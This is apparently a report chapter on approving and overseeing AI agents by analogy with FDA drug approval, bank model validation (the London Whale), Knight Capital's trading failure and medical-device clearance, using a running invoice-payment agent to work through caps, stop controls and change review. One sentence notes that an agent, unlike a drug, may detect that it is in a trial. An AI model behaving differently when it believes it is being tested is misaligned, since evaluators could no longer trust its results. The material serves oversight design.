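The FDA's most controversial recent decision against its advisers was to approve Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped two large trials early because the drug didn't seem to work. A later analysis suggested that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, but not in the other. In November 2020, the advisory committee voted almost unanimously against the drug. The FDA approved it in June 2021, according to RAPS. The agency's reason was that Aduhelm removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, which it considered reasonably likely to help patients.

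Congressional investigators found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in 12 months, according to Fortune (2022). The true number may be higher, because the FDA had no clear record of its meetings. Frequent contact can be useful, since an applicant who knows what evidence the board wants will submit a better application. But people who have spent a year helping with an application will find it hard to judge it impartially, so a board should have different people advise applicants and decide on approval.

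*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reviews 24 accelerated approvals and raises concerns about three, including Aduhelm. The FDA approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. For two of them, it considered analyses that weren't in the company's original plan. Aduhelm and one of the others are no longer on the market. The inspector general found a consistent approach and no formal scientific disputes in the other 21, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025).

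Unplanned analyses, like unreported test runs, are a problem because a company can choose to submit only the most favourable one. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA specify when an internal council must advise on such applications. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

### Approval on early evidence

The FDA approved Aduhelm through accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 for serious diseases. A company can win this approval by showing that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. A board does something similar when it approves an agent because of a good benchmark score and then waits to see how the agent performs at work.

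Many accelerated approvals have not been followed by proof that the drug helps patients. Researchers looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After at least five years, 63% had regular approval, but only 43% had been shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives, according to Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024). At least nine of the 46 therefore won regular approval without such proof, for instance because the second trial also measured a surrogate. Companies had withdrawn another 22%, and 15% still had trials under way, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

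This doesn't mean the FDA should have waited. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effects of early access to 90 uses of cancer drugs on older Americans covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme. About 179,000 patients gained access, and together they lived an extra 76,000 years. Three of the approvals produced 68% of that gain. More than half the patients took a drug for a use with no demonstrated survival benefit. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

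A stricter FDA would have spared many patients a useless drug and saved most of the money. It would also have delayed the three approvals that did the most good, because it couldn't have identified them for certain in advance. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends largely on what else Medicare could have bought with $20 billion.

The time a company takes to confirm a drug's benefit can indicate how well the drug works. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that cancer drugs that lengthened survival received regular approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. A company with good results has good reason to publish them, but a company already selling a doubtful drug has little reason to hurry a trial that could end those sales. Naci and colleagues note that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated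 approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial.

Congress has since made it easier for the FDA to withdraw these approvals, according to HealthDay (2024). A board could reverse the incentive more simply by putting an end date on any approval that depends on indirect evidence. If the invoice agent had to stop after three months unless the applicant produced good results from live work, the applicant would have a reason to collect those results quickly.

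### A rule for how sure to be

Suppose that approval brings a benefit *B* if a system is safe and does harm *H* if it isn't, and that the board thinks the probability of safety is *p*. On average, approval is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. Refusal is worth nothing, so the board should approve only if that sum is above zero, which means that

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the board should be at least 90% sure before approving. Suppose limits would reduce the harm from 9 to 1 and the benefit from 1 to 0.8. The threshold would then fall to 1/1.8, or about 56%, so a board that is 80% sure should refuse the unlimited version and approve the limited one.

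Limits on the invoice agent can greatly reduce how much proof the board needs. The agent would save about 937 hours a month, worth roughly €28,000 if a clerk's time costs €30 an hour. Suppose an unsafe agent would let five forged letters through in its first month, at a cost of €200,000, before the company stopped it. The board would need to be 88% sure that the agent was safe. If clerks spend eight hours calling suppliers back and catch 90% of the forgeries, the expected loss falls to €20,000 and the threshold to 42%, so the board needs much less testing.

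The board can also ask for another test before it decides. Suppose it is 80% sure that an agent is safe. A safe agent would pass the test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one would pass 20% of the time. A pass would raise the board's confidence to 95%. The table compares the board's options, ignoring the cost of the test and the delay.

| Decision | Average value |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 |
| Approve without limits | −1.00 |
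| Approve with limits | 0.44 |
| Test, and approve without limits after a pass | 0.40 |
| Test, and approve with limits after a pass | 0.57 |

With these numbers, limits add slightly more value than the test, and the board does best with both. The test adds 0.13 to the value of a limited approval. If the delay would reduce the value by more than that, the board should impose the limits and let the agent start.

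The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, which nobody can calculate exactly. If one member estimates 70% and another 95%, both would approve at a threshold of 56%, but at 90% they would need to resolve their disagreement. Members should at least write down where their estimates come from. The FDA's draft guidance on similar methods for drug trials treats the starting probability as information from before the study, not personal belief, according to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026).

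#### Why the best threshold depends on the disease

An ineffective drug can look good in a trial by luck. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of this, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the chance should be to do patients the least harm overall. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has no good treatment, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

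The method weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of refusing one that works, which leaves patients suffering from the disease. A useless drug still has side effects, which the researchers rate at 0.07 on a scale where death is 1. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), gives results for 25 diseases, including the four below. The last column shows the result of applying the rule above to the same estimates of harm.

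| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Confidence needed that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 9% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 28% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 58% |

Patients with pancreatic cancer have little to lose from a drug that fails, so they should accept much weaker proof. The best trial for them would still be large, with about 1,000 patients in each group. It would detect a drug that works as well as assumed almost 99% of the time, while conventional trials are designed to do so 80% or 90% of the time.

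These figures depend on the assumption that half of the drugs in such trials work. If only one in five did, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would fall below 10%. The calculation also leaves out any effect of the standard of proof on how many drugs are developed. FEE, a free-market think tank, argues that expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs, which would be another reason for leniency.

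The figure for Alzheimer's disease is twice the usual standard, but it does little to justify the approval of Aduhelm, because a stated 5% chance of error is accurate only if the company chose its analysis before it saw the data.

By the same reasoning, being 60% sure could be enough to let the invoice agent read invoices, but not to let it change bank details.

### An FDA for AI

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He said that a drug company has to persuade the FDA before it can sell a new drug, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least as much. He also guessed that things could become far worse within a year or two as AI helps to improve AI (IT之家, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*).

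Supporters can point to the history of drug law, in which Congress acted in 1938 and 1962 only after people had died or suffered terrible injuries. They want Congress to act earlier on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal of 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. According to the proposal, no federal law currently requires a company to evaluate the risks before a release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people shouldn't have to trust institutions about the outputs of AI when they could have verifiable evidence.

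#### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work. The most obvious difference is that a tablet on sale today contains the same active ingredient as the one in the trial, while the vendor of an agent may replace its model every few months. Medical devices with software are a closer precedent, because the FDA can approve some changes to them in advance.

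Drugs also have effects that researchers can count, such as deaths within five years. Deciding what to count is much harder for a model that millions of people use for purposes as different as homework and hacking. It is easy for the invoice agent, because a payment either reached the right account or didn't.

Drugs and AI agents differ less in their range of possible uses than they seem to. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, but American doctors may legally prescribe it for others. Aduhelm's first label covered far more patients than the group Biogen had mainly studied. An organisation can enforce limits on an agent more strictly than the FDA can enforce a label, because a payment system, for example, can reject any request outside the approved task.

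Agents are also easier to test than drugs in some respects. A company could randomly assign 10,000 invoices to an agent or to clerks and know most of the results within weeks, and the test wouldn't depend on anyone falling ill. But an agent, unlike a drug, may detect that it is in a trial.

The comparison therefore works fairly well for a single version of an agent that does one job, but badly for a general-purpose model. *Certified Safe* favours serious consideration of an approval system for frontier AI, but it makes seven recommendations that governments should pursue before applying one, and calls three of them urgent.

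#### The disagreement about frontier models

Much of the dispute is about how large *H* is. If a frontier model could do 999 times as much harm as good, a regulator would have to be 99.9% sure that it was safe. No existing test could justify that much confidence in such a complicated system, so the rule would amount to a ban. People who expect catastrophe think a ban would be right, while those who consider catastrophe very unlikely think that preventing it wouldn't justify giving up large benefits.

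Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is in the second group and would rather govern AI in each industry through existing laws. Lorica considers it more practical to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to build the next ones, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. U.S. officials had similar trouble with their voluntary framework for new models. According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model a few days before officials completed the framework.

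In medicine, the answer to Lorica's question is that Congress sets the standard and the FDA applies it, but the past few years make that answer less reassuring. The FDA overruled an almost unanimous committee on Aduhelm, and in 2025 new leaders cut the number of public meetings by more than half. An AI regulator could change just as quickly after an election.

Cost is another objection. The largest AI developers might be able to afford a billion dollars per approval, but that cost would keep almost everyone else out of the market, and some useful systems would never be built. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a milder version of this argument about the FDA's 2026 grid for medical devices that use generative AI. It warns that rules that strike the wrong balance in either direction could delay patients' access to helpful tools.

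The objection is strong against a single standard for all AI, but much weaker against a standard that varies with the possible harm. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon and an agent that pays invoices need different thresholds, just as pancreatic cancer and prostate cancer do. The invoice agent saves about €340,000 a year, which is too little to fund anything like a drug trial but easily enough for a month in shadow mode, a few skilled testers and a clerk to make phone calls.

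## Setting limits and validating independently: the record of banks and trading firms

Phone calls to suppliers lowered the confidence the board needed in the invoice agent from 88% to 42%, because the calls limit what a forged letter can cost. The lower figure depends on that limit and on the measured error rate, so somebody has to make sure the limit holds, and somebody who doesn't gain from approval has to measure the errors. Banks have done both for decades, because they rely on models to decide who gets a loan and how much a trader may risk. The financial industry's record includes two expensive failures in 2012. A unit of JPMorgan escaped a risk limit by changing the model that measured its risk, and the trading firm Knight Capital had a limit that it hadn't connected to the software that went wrong.

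### How banks approve a model

In banking, a model is a method of turning data into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Developers build and test the model. A separate group of validators then looks for weaknesses and can demand changes before the bank uses it. Internal auditors, who neither build nor validate models, check whether both groups did their jobs properly.

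The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked for "effective challenge" of models in their April 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7. This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, lacks competence if they have never worked with such a model, and lacks influence if traders can ignore them.

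Validators examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use. For a loan model, they might ask why it ignores rising interest rates and check whether about 2% of the borrowers it gave a 2% chance of default actually defaulted. The OCC (2011) warned that validation can reduce but not eliminate the risk from models, so banks should also limit how they use them.

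On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge, and validation still generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation, but should tell the relevant people about its weaknesses and consider limiting its use. The agencies also want banks to assess risk across models that share data or assumptions.

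The new guidance is less demanding in other respects. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They judge validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' place in the organisation. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices.

### Agents fall outside the new guidance

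SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that only follows fixed rules. If a bank used the invoice agent, the guidance would cover a statistical model that scored suppliers' letters for signs of fraud, but not the agent that released the money or the program that capped its payments.

The exclusion is reasonable to defend because validators can compare a loan model's estimates with later defaults, but an agent's email to a supplier has no single correct answer. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, accepts that the old framework didn't fit but objects that regulators removed it without a replacement. The article notes that the GAO had found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although it was labeled guidance.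 That law requires agencies to report rules to Congress, so the finding doesn't show that banks must follow SR 26-2.

The agencies tell banks to choose suitable controls for agents through their existing risk management and governance. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the three regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". More than seven months later, that request had not appeared in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which ran to 2 December, or in its *2026 news releases* (2026), which ran to 4 December.

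On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence", according to the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses this term for what it used to call artificial intelligence.

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. The OCC (2026) points out that a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

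Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that before deploying an agent, a bank may document much the same information as the invoice agent's dossier contains, including when a person must review or suspend the agent. The bank may also keep a complete inventory and give someone authority to approve the system at important stages. For more consequential agents, it may test how it would detect and contain a failure and suspend the system. These steps are close to what an approval board would want, but they are not binding on banks.

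Even so, banks can't safely ignore the subject. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, vendors and "kill switches" in routine examinations. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, add that regulators have asked whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. According to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers. Banks have less guidance on which answers would satisfy an examiner than on what they may be asked.

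### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. In early 2012, it held enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. By the end of the year, the positions had cost the bank about $6.2 billion.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The office had a $95 million limit on its value at risk, an estimate of the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012, the office went over its limit, and its positions pushed the whole bank over a separate limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million.

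The office adopted a new model for calculating value at risk instead of reducing its positions, and the bank's reviewers approved the model on 30 January. Measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, comfortably below the office's limit, although the positions were the same. The portfolio kept growing, from a net $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March.

#### How the model got through

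The office that needed a lower value-at-risk figure had developed the new model itself. A task force of JPMorgan's managers reported in 2013 that the modeller had never built a value-at-risk model before and worked for the trader who had asked for this one. The trader told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The reviewers asked for only limited comparisons between the model's predictions and actual results. The task force found some evidence that the pressure made the reviewers hurry, and thought it might have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

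The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and somebody had to copy data from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it mistakenly divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2% to 4%, the correct answer was 2 divided by 3, or 0.67, but the spreadsheet gave 2 divided by 6, or 0.33. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula made every change look half as large as it was.

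The task force thought the error had lowered the estimate of risk, though it may not explain the whole reduction. Staff in the office also believed, perhaps sincerely, that the old model exaggerated their risk. A reviewer can't rely on sincerity, because people find a lower number easier to believe when they would benefit from it. In May, the bank went back to the old model and raised its published estimate of the office's average risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

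JPMorgan had a separate group of reviewers, and SR 11-7 was nine months old, so on paper the bank had much of what regulators wanted. But the reviewers lacked the influence to make a powerful trading office wait, and they approved the model before the office had automated the calculation. If they had approved it only to run alongside the old model for three months, the discrepancy would have been visible every day, and the old limit would have stayed in force.

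#### What the limit could have done

The final loss of $6.2 billion was about 47 times the old model's estimate of $132 million, but that doesn't necessarily mean the old model was faulty. Value at risk estimates how often a daily loss should exceed some amount, not how bad the worst days could be or how much a bank could lose over months of them. Managers couldn't have predicted the final loss from the old model, but its estimate could have given them a reason to stop the portfolio from tripling.

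They might not have acted on it. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. One measure of exposure eventually exceeded its limit by more than 1,000%. Managers repeatedly raised limits or let the breaches continue, so the office had already learned that it could get past limits even without the new model.

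The invoice company should therefore set limits in amounts that the applicant can't recalculate. Suppose the board lets the agent make payments as long as the vendor's software estimates the expected loss from fraud at less than €20,000 a month. A software update that halves the estimate would let the agent pay out twice as much, even if security hadn't improved. A cap of €600,000 a day on money leaving the bank account doesn't depend on the vendor's estimate.

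### When regulators approve banks' own models

A bank's capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs its losses. Regulators require more of it for riskier loans. Since 2007, large European banks have been able to estimate some of these risks with their own models, if a regulator approves the models. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains from a model that makes its loans look safe.

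Under the international Basel formula for a typical company loan, a bank needs about €7.4 million of capital for €100 million of loans with a 1% annual chance of default, and about €9.2 million if the chance is 2%. A bank that reports 1% when the true figure is 2% can therefore hold about €1.8 million less capital than it should.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested whether German banks underestimated risk when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold. They compared the banks' predictions with actual defaults in Germany's credit register. For loans whose capital depended on the model, the default rate was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had predicted. The financial crisis, which surprised nearly everyone, could explain some of that gap. But banks had moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could also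 check loans that the same banks made in the same years but still held under the old system. They didn't find the same bias in those loans, for which a low estimate saved no capital.

The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their models understated, which suggests that somebody at the banks knew the real risk. In a later version of the study, the researchers found that banks with more to gain understated risk more. These findings are unusually good evidence that applicants shape a model to suit themselves, even when a regulator has to approve it.

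A regulator would struggle to see the problem in a single application. Suppose a bank has 200 similar loans and predicts that 1% of them, or two, will default. If the true rate is 2%, the expected number is four. But even if the bank's estimate is correct, four or more will default about 14% of the time. The researchers could see a pattern because they had thousands of loans from many banks.

Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) carried out 200 investigations of internal models at 65 banks and found more than 5,800 deficiencies. The banks could keep using the models if they corrected the deficiencies. The review raised risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base capital requirements, by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it covered. At the basic requirement of 8%, this comes to about €22 billion of extra capital.

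The ECB's review doesn't show that banks meant to mislead anyone. Poor data or missing records can cause a deficiency, and supervisors often demanded an extra margin for uncertainty, which raises requirements even if the errors were innocent. But regulators had already approved these models, so the first approval had clearly missed a lot. The German study is better evidence of the banks' motives, and the ECB's review shows how much work it takes to correct the results.

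International rules now also set an "output floor", which stops a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The European Union is phasing this in until 2030. The floor makes a bank with truly safe loans hold more capital than it needs, but it protects against undetected errors in the models.

A board for AI agents can use both methods. The applicant should be held to its promised accuracy after approval, so people who don't work for the applicant should compare that promise with the results. If the applicant promised that 1% of payments would be wrong, an independent reviewer would be very unlikely to find 20 errors in 1,000 payments by chance. The board can also set a limit that applies however good the test results are. For example, the agent might have to get consent for every payment above €10,000, even if the applicant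 reports an accuracy of 99.99%.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software installation error. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, the fault had been developing for years.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

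In July 2012, the firm added a feature and reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received the signal and started Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept trading on orders that had already been filled.

The server received only 212 customer orders but turned them into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Most traders would see the danger in positions that large at a firm with a few hundred million dollars of capital.

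Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The firm hadn't set up these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

### Rules for automated trading

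In the United States, the SEC's market access rule was already in force. Since 2011, it has required brokers to block orders that would exceed set credit or capital limits, or that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. European rules that took effect in 2018 also require tests, a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and authorisation by a person designated by senior management. The table shows how much each control would probably have helped.

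| Control | Probable effect at Knight |
|---|---|
| Limits checked before each order | Could have stopped the trading within seconds |
| Tests before deployment | Little, unless the firm also checked what each server was running |
| A stop control | Could have prevented much of the loss if somebody had used it within minutes |
| A named person's sign-off | Useful if that person had demanded proof that all eight servers matched |

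The first control matters most. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked this limit to the controls that could block orders. Over 45 minutes, the combined positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the server in about one second, before anyone in the office knew there was a problem.

A simpler check would have compared the number of shares traded with the number the customer had ordered. This needs no estimate of risk or opinion about the market. The invoice company's payment system can likewise compare the total paid on each invoice with the amount due, regardless of the agent's own record of what it has paid.

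The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the market access rule. It also found the chief executive's certificate inadequate, because it confirmed that Knight had a process for complying but not that its controls complied. A board that wants a named person to sign should therefore specify what that person must have seen, such as the system refusing a payment over the cap that morning.

### Caps for the invoice agent

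The invoice agent needs several caps because a thief or a fault can get around any one of them. Suppose a clerk already has to approve every payment above €10,000, and there are 800 of these each month. The other 9,200 payments average €1,000, so the agent releases about €438,000 on a normal working day.

A cap of €10,000 on each payment protects the company against one very large mistake, but not against many smaller ones. A faulty agent making one payment a minute could still send 480 payments of €10,000 in eight hours, a total of €4.8 million. Software can work much faster than that, as Knight's server did.

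A daily cap limits the total. If the company's busiest day last year came to €550,000, a cap of €600,000 would seldom interrupt normal work. The cap should count payments by every agent that draws on the same money, including those an agent has released but the bank hasn't yet completed. Otherwise, an agent could keep paying while the total was out of date.

A thief who has changed one supplier's bank details could still take the whole €600,000 in a day. The company can prevent that by capping how much each supplier can be paid without a person's consent, for example at €15,000 a week. The table shows the most that one changed account could receive in a day if all the other checks failed.

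| Caps in force | Largest loss through one changed account in a day |
|---|---|
| €10,000 per payment | €4.8 million at one payment a minute |
| The same, and €600,000 per day | €600,000 |
| The same, and €15,000 per supplier per week | €15,000 |

The supplier cap should also apply to each bank account. If a thief redirects payments for 20 suppliers to a single account, a cap applied only to each supplier would allow €300,000 in a week. Also capping the total paid to each account would limit the loss to €15,000. A thief could still take €60,000 through one account in four weeks, and the supplier might not complain before then. This is one reason to keep the telephone calls.

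A checkpoint like the one in Singapore's SAFR framework could apply all these caps before each payment. If it can't read the day's total, perhaps because a server is down, it should hold the payment instead of treating the total as zero.

Caps delay some legitimate payments. If 60 of them exceed the supplier cap each month and each takes two minutes to approve, a clerk spends two hours a month on them. That is little work for lowering the worst daily loss from one account by a factor of 40. A cap of €2,000 a week, however, might send clerks thousands of payments, too many to check properly. The right amount depends on the company's actual payments, so the applicant should run last year's invoices through the proposed caps and count how many they would have stopped.

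#### Who may raise a cap

The head of accounts payable will sometimes have a good reason to raise a cap, for example when 50 suppliers' invoices arrive at once after a holiday. This manager shouldn't be able to do it alone, because the department gains from fast payments and exceptions can quickly become normal, as they did at JPMorgan. The person who accepted the risk for the company could approve a higher cap that expires at the end of the day. Two people should still sign for very large payments. Certavixx Technologies, responding to a report by the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities), counts such dual authorisation among the report's strongest controls.

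The company should record every increase to the cap. One increase in a year is probably a sensible response to an unusual day, but if there are three a month, either the cap is too low or the company isn't treating it as a limit, and the board should find out which.

### A stop control that works

A person needs time to notice a fault, decide that it is serious and stop the agent. Suppose the agent starts sending 20 wrong payments a minute, averaging €1,000 each. It spends €20,000 a minute and reaches the daily cap after half an hour. If a clerk notices after ten minutes and needs another five to stop it, the agent will have sent €300,000.

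An automatic stop can react sooner. The agent normally releases about €55,000 an hour, so the company could halt it whenever an hour's total reaches €110,000. At the faulty rate, the stop would trigger after five and a half minutes, leaving €110,000 at risk instead of €300,000. Some busy hours would also trigger it unnecessarily, but this would do little harm. If the company also holds each day's payments until the next morning, it can still cancel most of the wrong ones.

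People need a stop control too, because an automatic one responds only to patterns that somebody anticipated. Under the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster describes it, a person who monitors a system should have the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Knight's staff presumably had the authority, but they had no written procedure for such an emergency and lost time looking for the cause. The invoice company should name a clerk and a deputy on each shift who may stop all payments without asking a manager, and it should not punish them for false alarms.

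The control should make the payment system reject the agent's credentials and freeze any payments the agent has queued. It shouldn't depend on the agent or the vendor's servers. It also shouldn't start by restoring an earlier version of the software. Knight did that before it knew what was causing its fault, and spread the fault from one server to eight. The company can safely let the agent keep reading invoices while people investigate, as long as no money moves.

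Testers should use the control on an ordinary working day while the agent is releasing small, real payments. They should measure the time until the last payment leaves, then try to send another with the agent's credentials. They should repeat the test with the deputy on duty and with the vendor's service switched off. A successful test in the afternoon doesn't show that anyone can stop the agent at seven in the morning, when the day's payments go out.

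Even twelve successful monthly tests would rule out only a failure rate above about 22%. The company therefore needs a second way to stop payments that doesn't share the same weakness, such as a standing agreement that its bank will block the account when an authorised employee calls. The dossier's fallback also matters, because a clerk who knows that stopping the agent means paying nobody may delay too long while making sure.

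## Handling changes, monitoring and withdrawal after approval

The board approves the invoice agent as it is on a particular day. Unlike a drug, the agent may differ from the tested version within weeks, even if nobody at the company changed it.

After approval, the vendor may replace the agent's underlying model, or the technical team may rewrite its instructions, for instance to make it firmer with suppliers who dispute deductions. An update to the payment software may let one request release several payments. The conditions the agent works in also change, for example when suppliers start writing their emails with AI, fraudsters learn which letters work, or the clerk who knew every supplier retires. The test results then no longer describe the agent's work, even if the software is exactly what the board approved.

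### Which changes need a new review

The board can sort changes by which evidence in the dossier each one undermines. Requiring a full application for every change would delay urgent security fixes, but if no change needed one, the approval would soon cover an agent that nobody had tested.

| Change to the invoice agent | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or permission, such as write access to supplier records | Full | No test covered what the agent could do with it |
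| Less human involvement at a step, or a permanently higher cap | Full | The board accepted the risk with the old limit in place |
| A model from another vendor, or a new generation from the same one | Full | Most of the test results concern the old model |
| A link to another agent that writes to the same records | Full | The two may be dangerous together |
| A minor update to the model | Light | The team can repeat the old tests and compare |
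| Rewritten instructions | Light | A few words can change how the agent treats a rule |
| Suppliers who write in a new language | Light | The old test cases don't represent them |
| A new layout for the weekly report | None | It doesn't affect what the agent does |
| Removal of a permission | None | The agent can only do less |

The amount of code altered is a poor guide to which row a change belongs in. Deleting one line can remove a consent button, and Boeing's extension of MCAS after its first safety assessment looked to its engineers like an adjustment to a familiar system. Even a stricter limit can cause trouble if it sends clerks more payments than they can check properly. The technical team should therefore report every change, and somebody who works for the board should choose the row.

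### Clearance by similarity

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the company lets the team install any update that leaves the agent's error rate at most 1.1 times the previous version's. After twelve monthly updates that each meet this limit, the error rate could be about 3.1 times (1.1^12) what the board approved.

American regulation of medical devices has a similar weakness. Makers of the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, generally need premarket approval, which requires their own evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review go through a quicker procedure named after section 510(k) of the federal law on food, drugs and devices. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must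 raise no new kind of question about safety and leave the device as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer usually doesn't need a clinical trial. The new device can then serve as the predicate for the next one.

In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the chain of earlier devices behind the ASR XL, a metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared in this way. They found 95, spread over more than five decades. Each comparison in such a chain may be reasonable, but nobody has to compare the last device with the first. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the implant in 2010 after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

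It is harder to show that clearance by similarity lets through more dangerous devices overall. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. Of the recalled devices, 71% had reached the market through 510(k) and 19% through premarket approval. But the FDA clears far more devices than it fully approves, so these shares are weak evidence of the risk of any one device. A later study of devices from 2008 to 2017 calculated recall rates instead, and found that about 11% of cleared devices and 27% of approved ones had been recalled. This doesn't mean premarket approval makes devices worse, because approved devices such as heart valves are more dangerous to begin with than cleared ones such as thermometers, and doctors report their faults more quickly.

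In 2023, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported that a cleared device was about six times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind if its predicate, the earlier device it was compared with, had had one. Some types of device are riskier than others, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a manufacturer that copies a design may well copy its faults, and a reviewer who asks only whether two devices are alike has little reason to look for them.

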